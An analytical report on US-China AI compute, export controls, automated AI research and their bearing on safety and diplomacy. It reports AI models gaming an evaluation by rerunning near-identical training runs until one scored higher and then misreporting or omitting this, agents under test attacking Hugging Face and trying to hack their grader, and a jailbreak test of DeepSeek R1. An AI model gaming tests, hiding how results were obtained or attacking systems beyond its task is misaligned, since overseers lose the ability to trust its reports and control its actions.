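The Navier–Stokes result doesn't settle whether total inference compute decides the outcome once AI does AI research. Nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents solved a related problem, about the Euler equations, in around 50 hours. The Navier–Stokes proof took up to 176 times as many agent-hours, but OpenAI does not report whether a much smaller group could have found it. Mathematics also suits large groups of agents unusually well, because automated proof checking takes little compute and testing an idea doesn't require training a model.

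Strongly diminishing returns to running more AI copies would reduce the value of a large compute advantage, and so of the export controls that protect it. The country with more compute could still use the extra chips for faster copies or larger models. Dean expects developers to favour faster copies over more copies by 2028 for this reason.

### Experiments as the bottleneck

An automated AI researcher needs compute to test an idea for a better training method, because it has to train models to do so. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a laboratory short of compute for experiments should run automated researchers only if their ideas are better than those of its best people, because every copy uses chips that could otherwise run experiments.

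Dean keeps the share of compute for running AI researchers at 6% for a similar reason. Doubling it to 12% by taking compute from experiments would cut the share for experiments from 35% to 29%. The company would then have twice as many AI researchers but 17% less compute to test their ideas.

Even if this objection is right, the country with less compute is still at a disadvantage. If both countries divide their compute in the same way, one with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many AI researchers and ten times as many experiments. The objection is a good reason to doubt that inference compute alone decides the outcome, but total compute remains just as important. The type of chip also becomes more important, because experiments rely heavily on arithmetic, where the H20 is weak.

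### One laboratory or a whole country

American companies don't pool their compute or share their best methods. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's main AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. If all five discover the same method separately, the United States gains little from the last four discoveries.

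Epoch AI also finds that the leading laboratories don't use much of the world's AI compute. The rest goes to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video generation, and other work. A government could redirect some of these chips in an emergency, but until then a country's total compute overstates how much research it can do.

China's compute is also split among many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese ones, and considers the number of Chinese developers a strength because they can try more approaches and build on one another's published models. But each has few chips, so none can run many AI researchers or large experiments.

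Dean expected China to combine most of its compute in one national effort by the end of 2027. If China had pooled all 2.8 million of its H100-equivalents in April 2026, that effort would have had 60% more compute than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But OpenAI's compute had quadrupled in each of the previous two years, and at that rate it would have reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents by about May. This fits the estimate from that month that OpenAI had about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. Pooling would have brought China roughly level with one American laboratory, and would have required shutting down nearly all its other AI services.

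### Memory bandwidth and the target of controls

Dean counts chips by arithmetic speed when estimating training, but by memory bandwidth when estimating how many AI researchers they can run. Copies on the same chip share one reading of the model's parameters, but the chip has to separately read each copy's cache of what that copy has read and written so far.

In Dean's example, 440 copies share one very large chip. To produce one more token for each copy, the chip reads 5 terabytes of parameters and 11 terabytes of cache. The cache, which is more than two-thirds of the total, grows with the number of copies. AIs doing long research tasks will need large caches, so bandwidth will probably matter more for them than for short chatbot conversations.

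Measured by memory bandwidth, China's H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times their total in H100-equivalents. China's ten-to-one disadvantage would therefore shrink for running AI researchers, but not for running their experiments.

Much AI policy focuses on training instead. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that US export controls and other rules assume progress comes mainly from ever-larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The EU's AI Act, for example, has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for training a model. Caputo warns that such rules could lose their effect if developers make progress in other ways, such as by letting models reason for longer before they answer.

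By Dean's figures, pretraining could fall from 24% of the leading company's compute in 2024 to 1% in late 2027.

Chip controls should survive this change better than training-run thresholds, because developers also need chips for inference and experiments. But the details would have to change. TPP, the measure in the US rules, ignores bandwidth. The remote-access rule starts at about 760 H100s, so a company might still be able to run separate copies of a model by renting smaller amounts from many unconnected operators. Chips rented this way would be of little use for training a large model.

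Inference also makes early sales more important. A chip that China bought in 2024 may be too slow for a leading training run in 2028, but it can still run AI systems that do research. To limit how many of these systems China can run in 2028, export controls need to reduce the number of chips it gets in earlier years.

### Tests of AI doing AI research

All of this assumes that AI can do the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train an AI model after pretraining. Human researchers had recently published such a method, but neither model had seen it. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

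Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to the human result. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. It also made training much slower, and at comparable training times that figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models reported misleading results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and the transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them.

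Newer models probably knew about the human method from their training data. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of it and got the highest score of any model, but fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to use it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that models still have trouble both having ideas and carrying them out.

These failures limit the value of running more copies. If people have to check every result for exaggeration, a laboratory with 600,000 AI researchers will need many human reviewers or another reliable way to find false claims. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also criticizes most tests of AI research for using narrow tasks with easily checked answers. In two case studies with open-ended questions from unpublished papers, agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected the results.

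AI is already more useful for routine research. The Decoder reports that Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. It also reports that Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach. These reports are compatible with Epoch AI's results, because applying a known method is easier than inventing one.

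Epoch AI tested only one invention, and the models it tested may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The claim about AI researchers is therefore a forecast, though possibly for the next year or two.

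### How far Chinese models trail

Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between US and Chinese AI at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

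Percentages like these are hard to interpret because they depend on the tests. Two models may score almost the same on easy tests and very differently on harder ones. In July, the American and British governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test in which models turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives K3's overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the best American models. On Artificial Analysis's office-work test, by contrast, K3 came second to Claude Fable 5.

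The gap is easier to compare with the lead Anthropic hopes for when it is measured in time. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's testing institute, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*). In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and barriers to distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind.

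| Measure | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index of model ability | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |
| Ahmed | Forecast, November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were four months behind closed ones, or 8 points on its index. It estimates that the leading models improve by 14 points a year over the long run. At that pace 8 points would take about seven months, so a four-month lag suggests that closed models had been improving faster than usual. If AI speeds up AI research, a four-month lead could mean a much larger gap in ability.

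All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. OpenAI described the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time. Companies will use their best internal models for research, so the gap between US and Chinese internal models matters most. That gap is probably wider than the published figures, unless Chinese companies are holding back equally strong models.

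### How distillation, open weights and theft shorten the lead

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. At $50 per million tokens, the price Willison used, 10 billion tokens of carefully chosen answers would cost $500,000. Replacing all of a laboratory's generated training data this way would cost much more. Dean guesses that OpenAI generated about 35 trillion tokens for its early reasoning models, which would cost $1.75 billion at the same price.

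A company can distil only models it has access to. If an American company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and a Chinese company then needs three months to distil it, the Chinese company is nine months behind. Dean expects companies to delay releases in 2027 because their best models will be valuable for internal research. Those delays would make distillation less useful just as automated research begins, though a company that needs revenue may not want to wait.

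Developers don't need to distill a model with open weights, since they can download it. Open weights mostly help weaker Chinese developers catch up with stronger ones, because the best American models are closed. American companies can study the Chinese models too. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models to themselves, which would slow this sharing.

Theft could close the gap in models completely for a while. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits each it takes up 1.4 terabytes, and a stolen American model of that size would fit on one ordinary hard drive. It would include unreleased abilities that distillation couldn't copy, but the thief would still have to develop or steal the next version.

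None of these methods supplies the chips. Holding a model of K3's size in memory takes at least ten H200s or fifteen H20s, which leaves almost no space for the cache. A group of that size can run several copies at once, but each copy adds its own cache and uses more of the bandwidth. In the worked example, stealing the better model would therefore increase the smaller country's AI researchers from 30,000 to 60,000, while the larger country would still have 600,000.

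## Projections of China's share of world AI compute to 2030 and beyond

The ten-to-one ratio in that example is a round number. Estimates of China's actual share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 14%, and they differ mostly because they count different things.

### Electricity or H100-equivalents

*Europe 2031*, a 2026 scenario about Europe's place in AI, uses Epoch AI's data on chip ownership to measure China's share in two ways. China has 11.5% by the electrical power its chips draw, but only about 5% in H100-equivalents. For both to be true, the rest of the world must get about two and a half times as much compute from each watt:

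(0.115 ÷ 0.885) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 2.5

*Europe 2031* attributes this to the lower efficiency of Chinese hardware. According to Blablová and Rahman, Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 1.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for Nvidia's H100 and 2.25 trillion for its newer B200. Lower efficiency explains only part of the gap, because the world still has many H100s, which are closer to the 910C in efficiency.

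The H20 probably explains much of the rest, so some of China's apparent inefficiency results from American export rules. Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic speed to 15% of the H100's to comply with those rules, but the chip can still draw 400 watts, more than half as much as an H100. China's 1.5 million H20s therefore use up to 600 megawatts to provide 224,000 H100-equivalents. The same power could run about 860,000 H100s.

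Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia is an extreme case of high power use per unit of compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Dean expected a world average of 0.7 kilowatts in 2026, including cooling. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 megawatts in early 2028, so the added chips would need even more power per H100-equivalent.

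*Europe 2031* measures AI compute by power because policymakers have to plan electricity grids, and because it mainly compares Europe and the United States, which both buy the same chips. Power is a poor measure of China's position. If a country switched to chips that used twice as much electricity for the same work, its share by power would rise, but its AI would not improve.

H100-equivalents can understate China's capacity for inference because they ignore memory. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's in compute but 3.2% in memory bandwidth. Measures that also include the links between chips may favour the United States again. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If most of the extra growth in agent capacity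 came from Nvidia's newest systems, which China can't legally buy, China's share of that capacity has fallen.

### Owner, location and access

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, compared with about 25% for Google alone. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The table adds both, using Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's for rented chips, and a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

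| Chips counted | H100-equivalents | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| The same, with smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| The same, with smuggled and rented chips | 2.85 million | 14% |

The last row is the least certain. At King's upper limit for renting, which King thinks is far too high, Chinese companies would have had more than half of the world's compute.

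Counting by location gives a result close to the second row. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes an analysis of customs records from October 2026, in which 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia counts as Malaysian in this analysis. The count by location therefore shows what China would keep if the US cut off all renting, whereas a count by access also includes the chips abroad that its developers can use today.

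### What China added in 2026

Erich Grunewald forecast that in 2026 China would acquire compute equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. A B300 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so his central estimate equals about 800,000 H100s. He expected legally imported H200s to make up 60% of the total and Huawei chips made in China 25%. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei Ascend chips made illegally abroad. He didn't count rented chips.

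Most of the 480,000 H200s that Grunewald's forecast implies did not reach China. According to AsiaOne, several of the ten approved buyers got about 10,000 each. If all ten did, China received about 100,000, roughly a fifth of the forecast. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales implies a similar number, assuming $25,000 per chip.

At the same price, the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion, more than six times the sales Nvidia reported. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales to China, or the count is too high. The count comes from two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

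Grunewald was also wrong about Huawei, this time by underestimating it. He expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to hold it back, and his forecast implies about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates 880,000, because Huawei avoided the shortage by using slower memory and foreign HBM.

| Source | Grunewald's forecast (H100-equivalents) | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Legally imported H200s | 480,000 | 100,000 |
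| Huawei chips made in China | 200,000 | 880,000, including chips with foreign parts |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 120,000 | 120,000–310,000, smuggled chips only |
| Total | 800,000 | 1.1–1.3 million |

There is no good estimate of smuggling in 2026 yet, so the revised range runs from Grunewald's figure to ChinaTalk's figure for 2025. The total also leaves out chips from Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers, and weaker Nvidia chips. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped to China in the first half of the year, before the H200 deliveries began. If the chips it counted were about as powerful as H20s, they would add 100,000 H100-equivalents.

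The revised total equals 440,000 to 520,000 B300s, which is above Grunewald's central estimate but within his range. His two large errors partly cancelled each other out. If the chips in Hong Kong count as China's, the total is at least 680,000, which is above his range.

Even so, China's share probably fell in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock grew at that rate, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. That is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia alone will produce 23 million this year, and its finding that Broadcom shipped another 2 million in Google's chips in the third quarter. China would have about 3 million, or 6% of the total, down from 9% a year earlier. To keep its 9% share, it would have needed about 2.7 million new H100-equivalents, more than twice what it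 seems to have obtained. The 6% is a rough estimate and may be too low, since Epoch AI's customs-based figure is 10%.

### Five forecasts in different units

In his April 2025 forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean projected that China would keep about 12% of the world's compute until the end of 2027. He estimated that China's four largest internet companies owned 9% at the end of 2024, but that Chinese companies used 14%. The higher figure rests on his assumption that Chinese companies used about half of the chips outside the US and China. He expected smuggling to continue, enforcement to stay poor, and Chinese chips to remain about three years behind Nvidia's.

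Dean put the world total at 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, so his 12% share for China would be 12 million. China will probably enter 2027 with about 4 million, including rented chips. It would need 8 million more in a year, but even McGuire's generous estimate for Huawei is only about 2 million. Unless imports or renting grow enormously, Dean's share for China will be too high. His world total looks too low, since he expected 40 million by the end of 2026.

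*Europe 2031* projects that China's share of world AI compute will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031. An earlier version of its compute forecast takes the 15% figure from the AI Futures Project's forthcoming scenario, *AI 2030*. The world's AI chips would draw about 370 gigawatts in 2031, up from 30 at the start of 2026. Growth would slow from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines.

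The forecast measures China's share by electrical power. If Chinese chips remain 2.5 times less efficient, a 15% share of power equals about 7% of compute in H100-equivalents. If the efficiency gap doubles, it equals 3.4%, so China's share of compute would be smaller than it is today even if the power forecast is correct.

Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis compares the yearly output of Huawei and Nvidia, so estimating China's national share would require adding other chipmakers and imports. Besides the 1% figure for 2028, the analysis includes an optimistic case for 2030, in which China's HBM production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

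The research firm Bernstein is more bullish on China and thinks it could match the United States by 2035.

Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese companies will supply 76% of China's AI chips by 2030. This figure measures self-sufficiency, not China's share of world compute. If China gets 5% of the world's new compute and Chinese companies supply 76% of that, they supply 3.8% of the world total. If imports stopped, the 76% would rise to 100%, even though China would have less compute.

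| Forecast | Unit | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | H100-equivalents, by access | Leaky controls, Chinese chips three years behind | About 12% through 2027 |
| *Europe 2031*, 2026 | Electrical power | World growth slows for lack of EUV machines | 11% now, 15% by 2031 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Huawei's yearly output as a share of Nvidia's | Only Chinese HBM | About 1% in 2028 |
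| Epoch AI, optimistic case | Huawei's 2030 output as a share of Nvidia's in 2028 | HBM production grows 18-fold | 12–18% |
| Bernstein | China against the United States | Implied: China grows much faster than the US | Parity possible by 2035 |
| Morgan Stanley | Domestic part of China's own supply | Not a forecast of world share | 76% by 2030 |

Forecasters also lack basic data about China's plans. The Federal Reserve (2026) left China out of its chart of planned AI clusters to 2030 because too little information was available, and it treated its count of existing Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

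### Which assumption matters most for 2030

In the middle of the range for Epoch AI's optimistic case, China would produce 15 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia would produce nearly 100 million in 2028, and it makes about three-quarters of the world's AI compute today, so foreign companies together might produce 130 million in 2028. If their output then grew by half each year, much more slowly than now, it would reach about 300 million in 2030, and China's share of world output that year would be roughly 5%.

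China's share of new compute = (Chinese output + imports) ÷ (Chinese output + foreign output)

Without imports, that is 15 ÷ 315, or about 5%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | China's share of new compute in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| China makes half as much HBM | 2% |
| Chinese companies can afford only half the chips | 2% |
| Chinese chips get twice as much compute from the same memory | 9% |
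| Foreign output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 2% |
| Lack of power or money holds foreign output at its 2028 level | 10% |
| China imports a tenth of foreign output | 14% |

The result depends most on imports. A tenth of foreign output is a lot, but it is close to the share of Nvidia's output that McGuire modelled as H200 sales to China in 2026. When factories are already working at full capacity, imports also raise China's share by reducing the supply for everyone else, as IFP points out.

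If imports resumed with better chips, China's high costs would also matter less. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As, cut-down Blackwell chips that Nvidia designed for China, would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s.

Projections for 2030 therefore depend most on whether Washington allows sales on this scale and whether Beijing accepts them. Such sales could triple China's share of new compute, but Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it might let in only a fraction of the chips. Releasing all 600,000 chips from Hong Kong today would add just over one percentage point to China's share of the world's stock.

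### Electricity and money

China has far more electricity to spare than the US. *US vs China*, an anonymous online dashboard whose figures deserve some caution, lists China's new generating capacity as 429 gigawatts in 2024 and about 540 in 2025, compared with 51 and about 60 in the US. These figures count solar and wind farms at their maximum output, so the difference in usable electricity is smaller than it looks. The dashboard also lists transformer waiting times of 143 weeks in the US and 48 in China.

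*Europe 2031* forecasts that China's AI chips will draw 56 gigawatts by 2031, up from about 3.5. The whole increase equals a tenth of the power capacity China added in 2025 alone. American chips are forecast to draw roughly 255 gigawatts, which requires about 40 more each year, or two-thirds of the capacity the US added in 2025. Electricity will therefore hardly limit China, though it could seriously limit the United States.

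A shortage of power would reduce the American share of AI compute more in gigawatts than in H100-equivalents, because a company that can't get more electricity can still replace its old chips with more efficient ones. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell.

Money is a bigger problem for China. Epoch AI puts the cost of the Horinger data centre at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. It assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which has half the compute of an H100, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the chips alone cost $40,000 per H100-equivalent from Huawei and $16,000 from Nvidia. For work that depends on memory bandwidth, the two chips give about the same value for money.

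At $40,000 each, the 15 million H100-equivalents in the optimistic case would cost $600 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* cites a projection of $67 billion for the whole Chinese AI chip market in 2030. That sum would buy 15 million only if the price fell to about $4,500, a ninth of today's. Dean expected the world's cost per H100-equivalent to fall by 70% between 2023 and 2027. If the price fell by a similar proportion by 2030, $67 billion would buy about 5.6 million, and China's share of new compute would be 2% instead of 5%.

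The market could grow faster than that projection, especially if AI becomes much more valuable. But Chinese developers don't yet earn enough from AI to pay for such growth, so the money would have to come from advertising, cloud services or the state. Epoch AI finds that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be able to expand their compute rapidly for a few more years, but thinks that continuing after that would require AI to transform the economy. If it does, they can afford the chips. If AI progress disappoints investors, chip output outside China could stall, which would raise China's share of world compute even if Chinese factories did no better than expected. China is therefore likely to catch up faster if transformative AI arrives late.

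### EUV and the years after 2030

A working Chinese EUV machine in 2030 would have almost no effect on that year's compute, because SMIC would still have to install it, raise yields and produce the new chips in volume. EUV might then allow SMIC to match the transistor density that Nvidia gets from TSMC today, which is about twice SMIC's current density. In the calculation for 2030, doubling the compute of each Chinese chip raises China's share from 5% to 9%, but in practice this gain would come some years later, when TSMC will have more advanced processes.

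The number of EUV machines China has matters as much as the date it gets its first one. *Europe 2031* projects about 700 EUV machines in use worldwide by 2031, based on an estimate by Dylan Patel. If China had ten that worked as well as ASML's, it would have 1.4% of the total. So if China got its first EUV machine in 2030, a large Chinese share of world AI compute would probably come around 2035 or later. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect large-scale production on Chinese EUV machines before 2037.

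To catch up by Bernstein's date, China would have to sharply reverse the current trend. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, according to Epoch AI's count of chips by location. To match the United States by the end of 2035, China's stock would have to grow about 25% faster than America's every year from now on. If China only starts to catch up after 2030, and the gap is no wider by then, its stock would have to grow nearly 50% faster for five years. In 2026, Huawei's output grew by roughly 40%, while world output grew by 150%.

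China could still reach parity in 2035 if a lack of power or money slows American compute growth to about 1.25-fold a year, as in *Europe 2031*, while China expands its memory production and starts making 7 nm chips on its own DUV machines in the early 2030s. Large imports would also help. China would reach parity in electrical power several years before parity in compute, so a headline saying that China had caught up might refer only to power.

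## Effects on AI safety, rivalry and the risk of war over Taiwan

The value of a larger share of the world's compute depends on how the United States and its allies use it and how China responds. Supporters of the controls hope that a lead will give developers time to make AI safe. Critics expect the controls to intensify the rivalry, and some think they make a war over Taiwan more likely.

### Buying time for safety

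Dario Amodei argued in an interview with ChinaTalk, soon after DeepSeek released R1, that export controls could help safety. If the United States and China are level at every stage, he said, both will keep pushing ahead because AI has so much economic and military value. If the United States is two years ahead, its developers could spend six months making their systems safe and still lead by 18 months. Gaining that lead by speeding up would leave less time for care, so Amodei wants export controls to provide some of it by slowing China. He presented this as a guess and said it "may be futile".

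Anthropic adds that governments in a close race may avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. It also doubts that Chinese developers would be careful if they led. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test using a common jailbreaking technique, one version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

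The current US lead is too short for Amodei's plan. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, so a six-month US delay would leave a lead of about one month. Amodei now wants an extra year or two for safety work, which would use up the whole lead Anthropic hopes for if China kept going at the same speed.

Amodei nevertheless writes that coordinated pacing doesn't have to sacrifice the American lead. He could be right if slower American progress also slowed Chinese developers, who partly depend on distilling American models and would have less to copy. But a Chinese company with enough chips could do more of its own research instead, so this slowdown would also depend on the controls.

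A government may also prefer to keep its lead rather than give some of it up for safety. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how officials and companies in several countries cite fear of losing the race to argue against safety rules. Anthropic could reply that a larger lead would weaken that argument, but a president who wants to protect the lead could be just as reluctant to add guardrails with a 24-month lead as with a seven-month one.

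Abiri also argues that speed gained by dropping safety rules doesn't last, since the measured gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The argument is weaker against chip controls, which are meant to keep that gap from closing.

American companies also compete with one another, and a lead over China doesn't change that. In July 2026, when OpenAI was ahead of every Chinese developer, agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He accepts that American companies need common rules as well as a lead, and thinks such rules are achievable because one government can bind all the companies.

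### Whether slowing down requires a lead

In his 2026 proposals, Amodei treats the US lead over China as a condition for slowing AI development. He proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries, and coordination with China. The first two don't need Beijing's agreement, but they are much riskier for the United States if China is close behind. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

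Other advocates of slower development don't rely on an American lead. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause that would include all the key developers and that outsiders could verify. If outsiders could confirm that everyone had stopped, nobody would need a head start.

Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and he questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to provide that advantage. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which arms itself in response.

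American officials present chip controls as protection against Chinese weapons and cyberattacks, while Chinese officials see them as an attempt to hold their country back. How much the controls have added to the AI race is less clear, because both countries had strong economic and military reasons to pursue AI anyway.

The disagreement changes with the expected date of transformative AI. If transformative AI is two years away, cooperation is most urgent, but the two governments have little time to negotiate limits and find ways to verify them. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warn that most institutions, including governments, already can't keep up with AI. On such a short timeline, an existing lead is more dependable than a treaty nobody has drafted, though a seven-month lead provides little time. David Manheim instead argues that if timelines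 are short, fights over hardware waste the last chance to cooperate.

If transformative AI arrives between 2030 and 2035, the controls might have given the United States a larger lead by then, and the US and Chinese governments could also have tested ways of checking each other's data centres.

After 2035 the lead will probably have shrunk, and the United States may have lost a tool for enforcing an agreement to limit compute. While China relies on foreign chips, governments can count legal sales and withhold new ones. Once China makes enough of its own, enforcing a limit would require inspectors in Chinese factories or data centres. Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, so at most the controls bring this problem forward.

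### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The controls have not stopped the United States and China from discussing AI. At the two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States tightened its chip rules about two weeks later. Amodei told ChinaTalk he understood that China had shown little interest in earlier American attempts to discuss safety.

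The 2026 talks went further, producing a limited agreement despite Beijing's anger about the chip controls. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed a channel for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The negotiators kept chip controls out of the discussion, Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two presidents agreed to set up the channel and an AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). China's commerce ministry had condemned Amodei's plan for cooperation and a chip ban less than two weeks before the agreement, as Stan reported.

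In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. BIS then issued its remote-access rule just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The meeting went ahead and was friendly, but Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. In public, Washington was the more reluctant partner at the summit. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

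These agreements are modest. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Nothing in Xinhua's list commits either country to slowing down. China might have agreed to more without the controls, but it might also have seen less reason to talk.

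Anthropic thinks talks go best when the United States is far ahead. But the United States and China set up their dialogue when published estimates showed the gap between their models at or near a record low. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that compelling evidence of danger might also persuade rivals to cooperate. The agreement came about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, though the timing alone doesn't show that the attack prompted it.

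The United States could also offer to relax chip controls in return for safety commitments. So far it has traded them for minerals instead.

### Rare earths and the 2025 truce

Chinese retaliation is an early drawback of export controls. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony. Manufacturers use these materials in products such as chips, infrared lenses and ammunition.

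China's strongest leverage comes from rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors, weapons and electronics. It introduced strict export controls on some of them in April 2025 to retaliate against Trump's tariffs, according to The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026). The chip controls therefore didn't cause this dispute, but Beijing could use its new leverage against them, as in that summer's deal over the H20.

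The chip controls played a more direct part in the next confrontation. China announced much wider rare-earth controls on 9 October 2025, soon after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of firms already on it. In the truce three weeks later, each country suspended its measure. Fortune (2025) reported that China also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies and to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite.

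Beijing won a year's delay to the Entity List extension but did not get the United States to drop its limits on advanced AI chips or chipmaking tools. The delay matters a lot if transformative AI arrives in 2027 but little if it arrives in 2040.

The United States got less than it announced. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. Six months later, China's April 2025 controls still tightly restricted exports of some rare earths. The White House then announced a new Chinese promise to address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, but S&P Global (2026) found no mention of a rare-earth deal in Beijing's follow-up statements.

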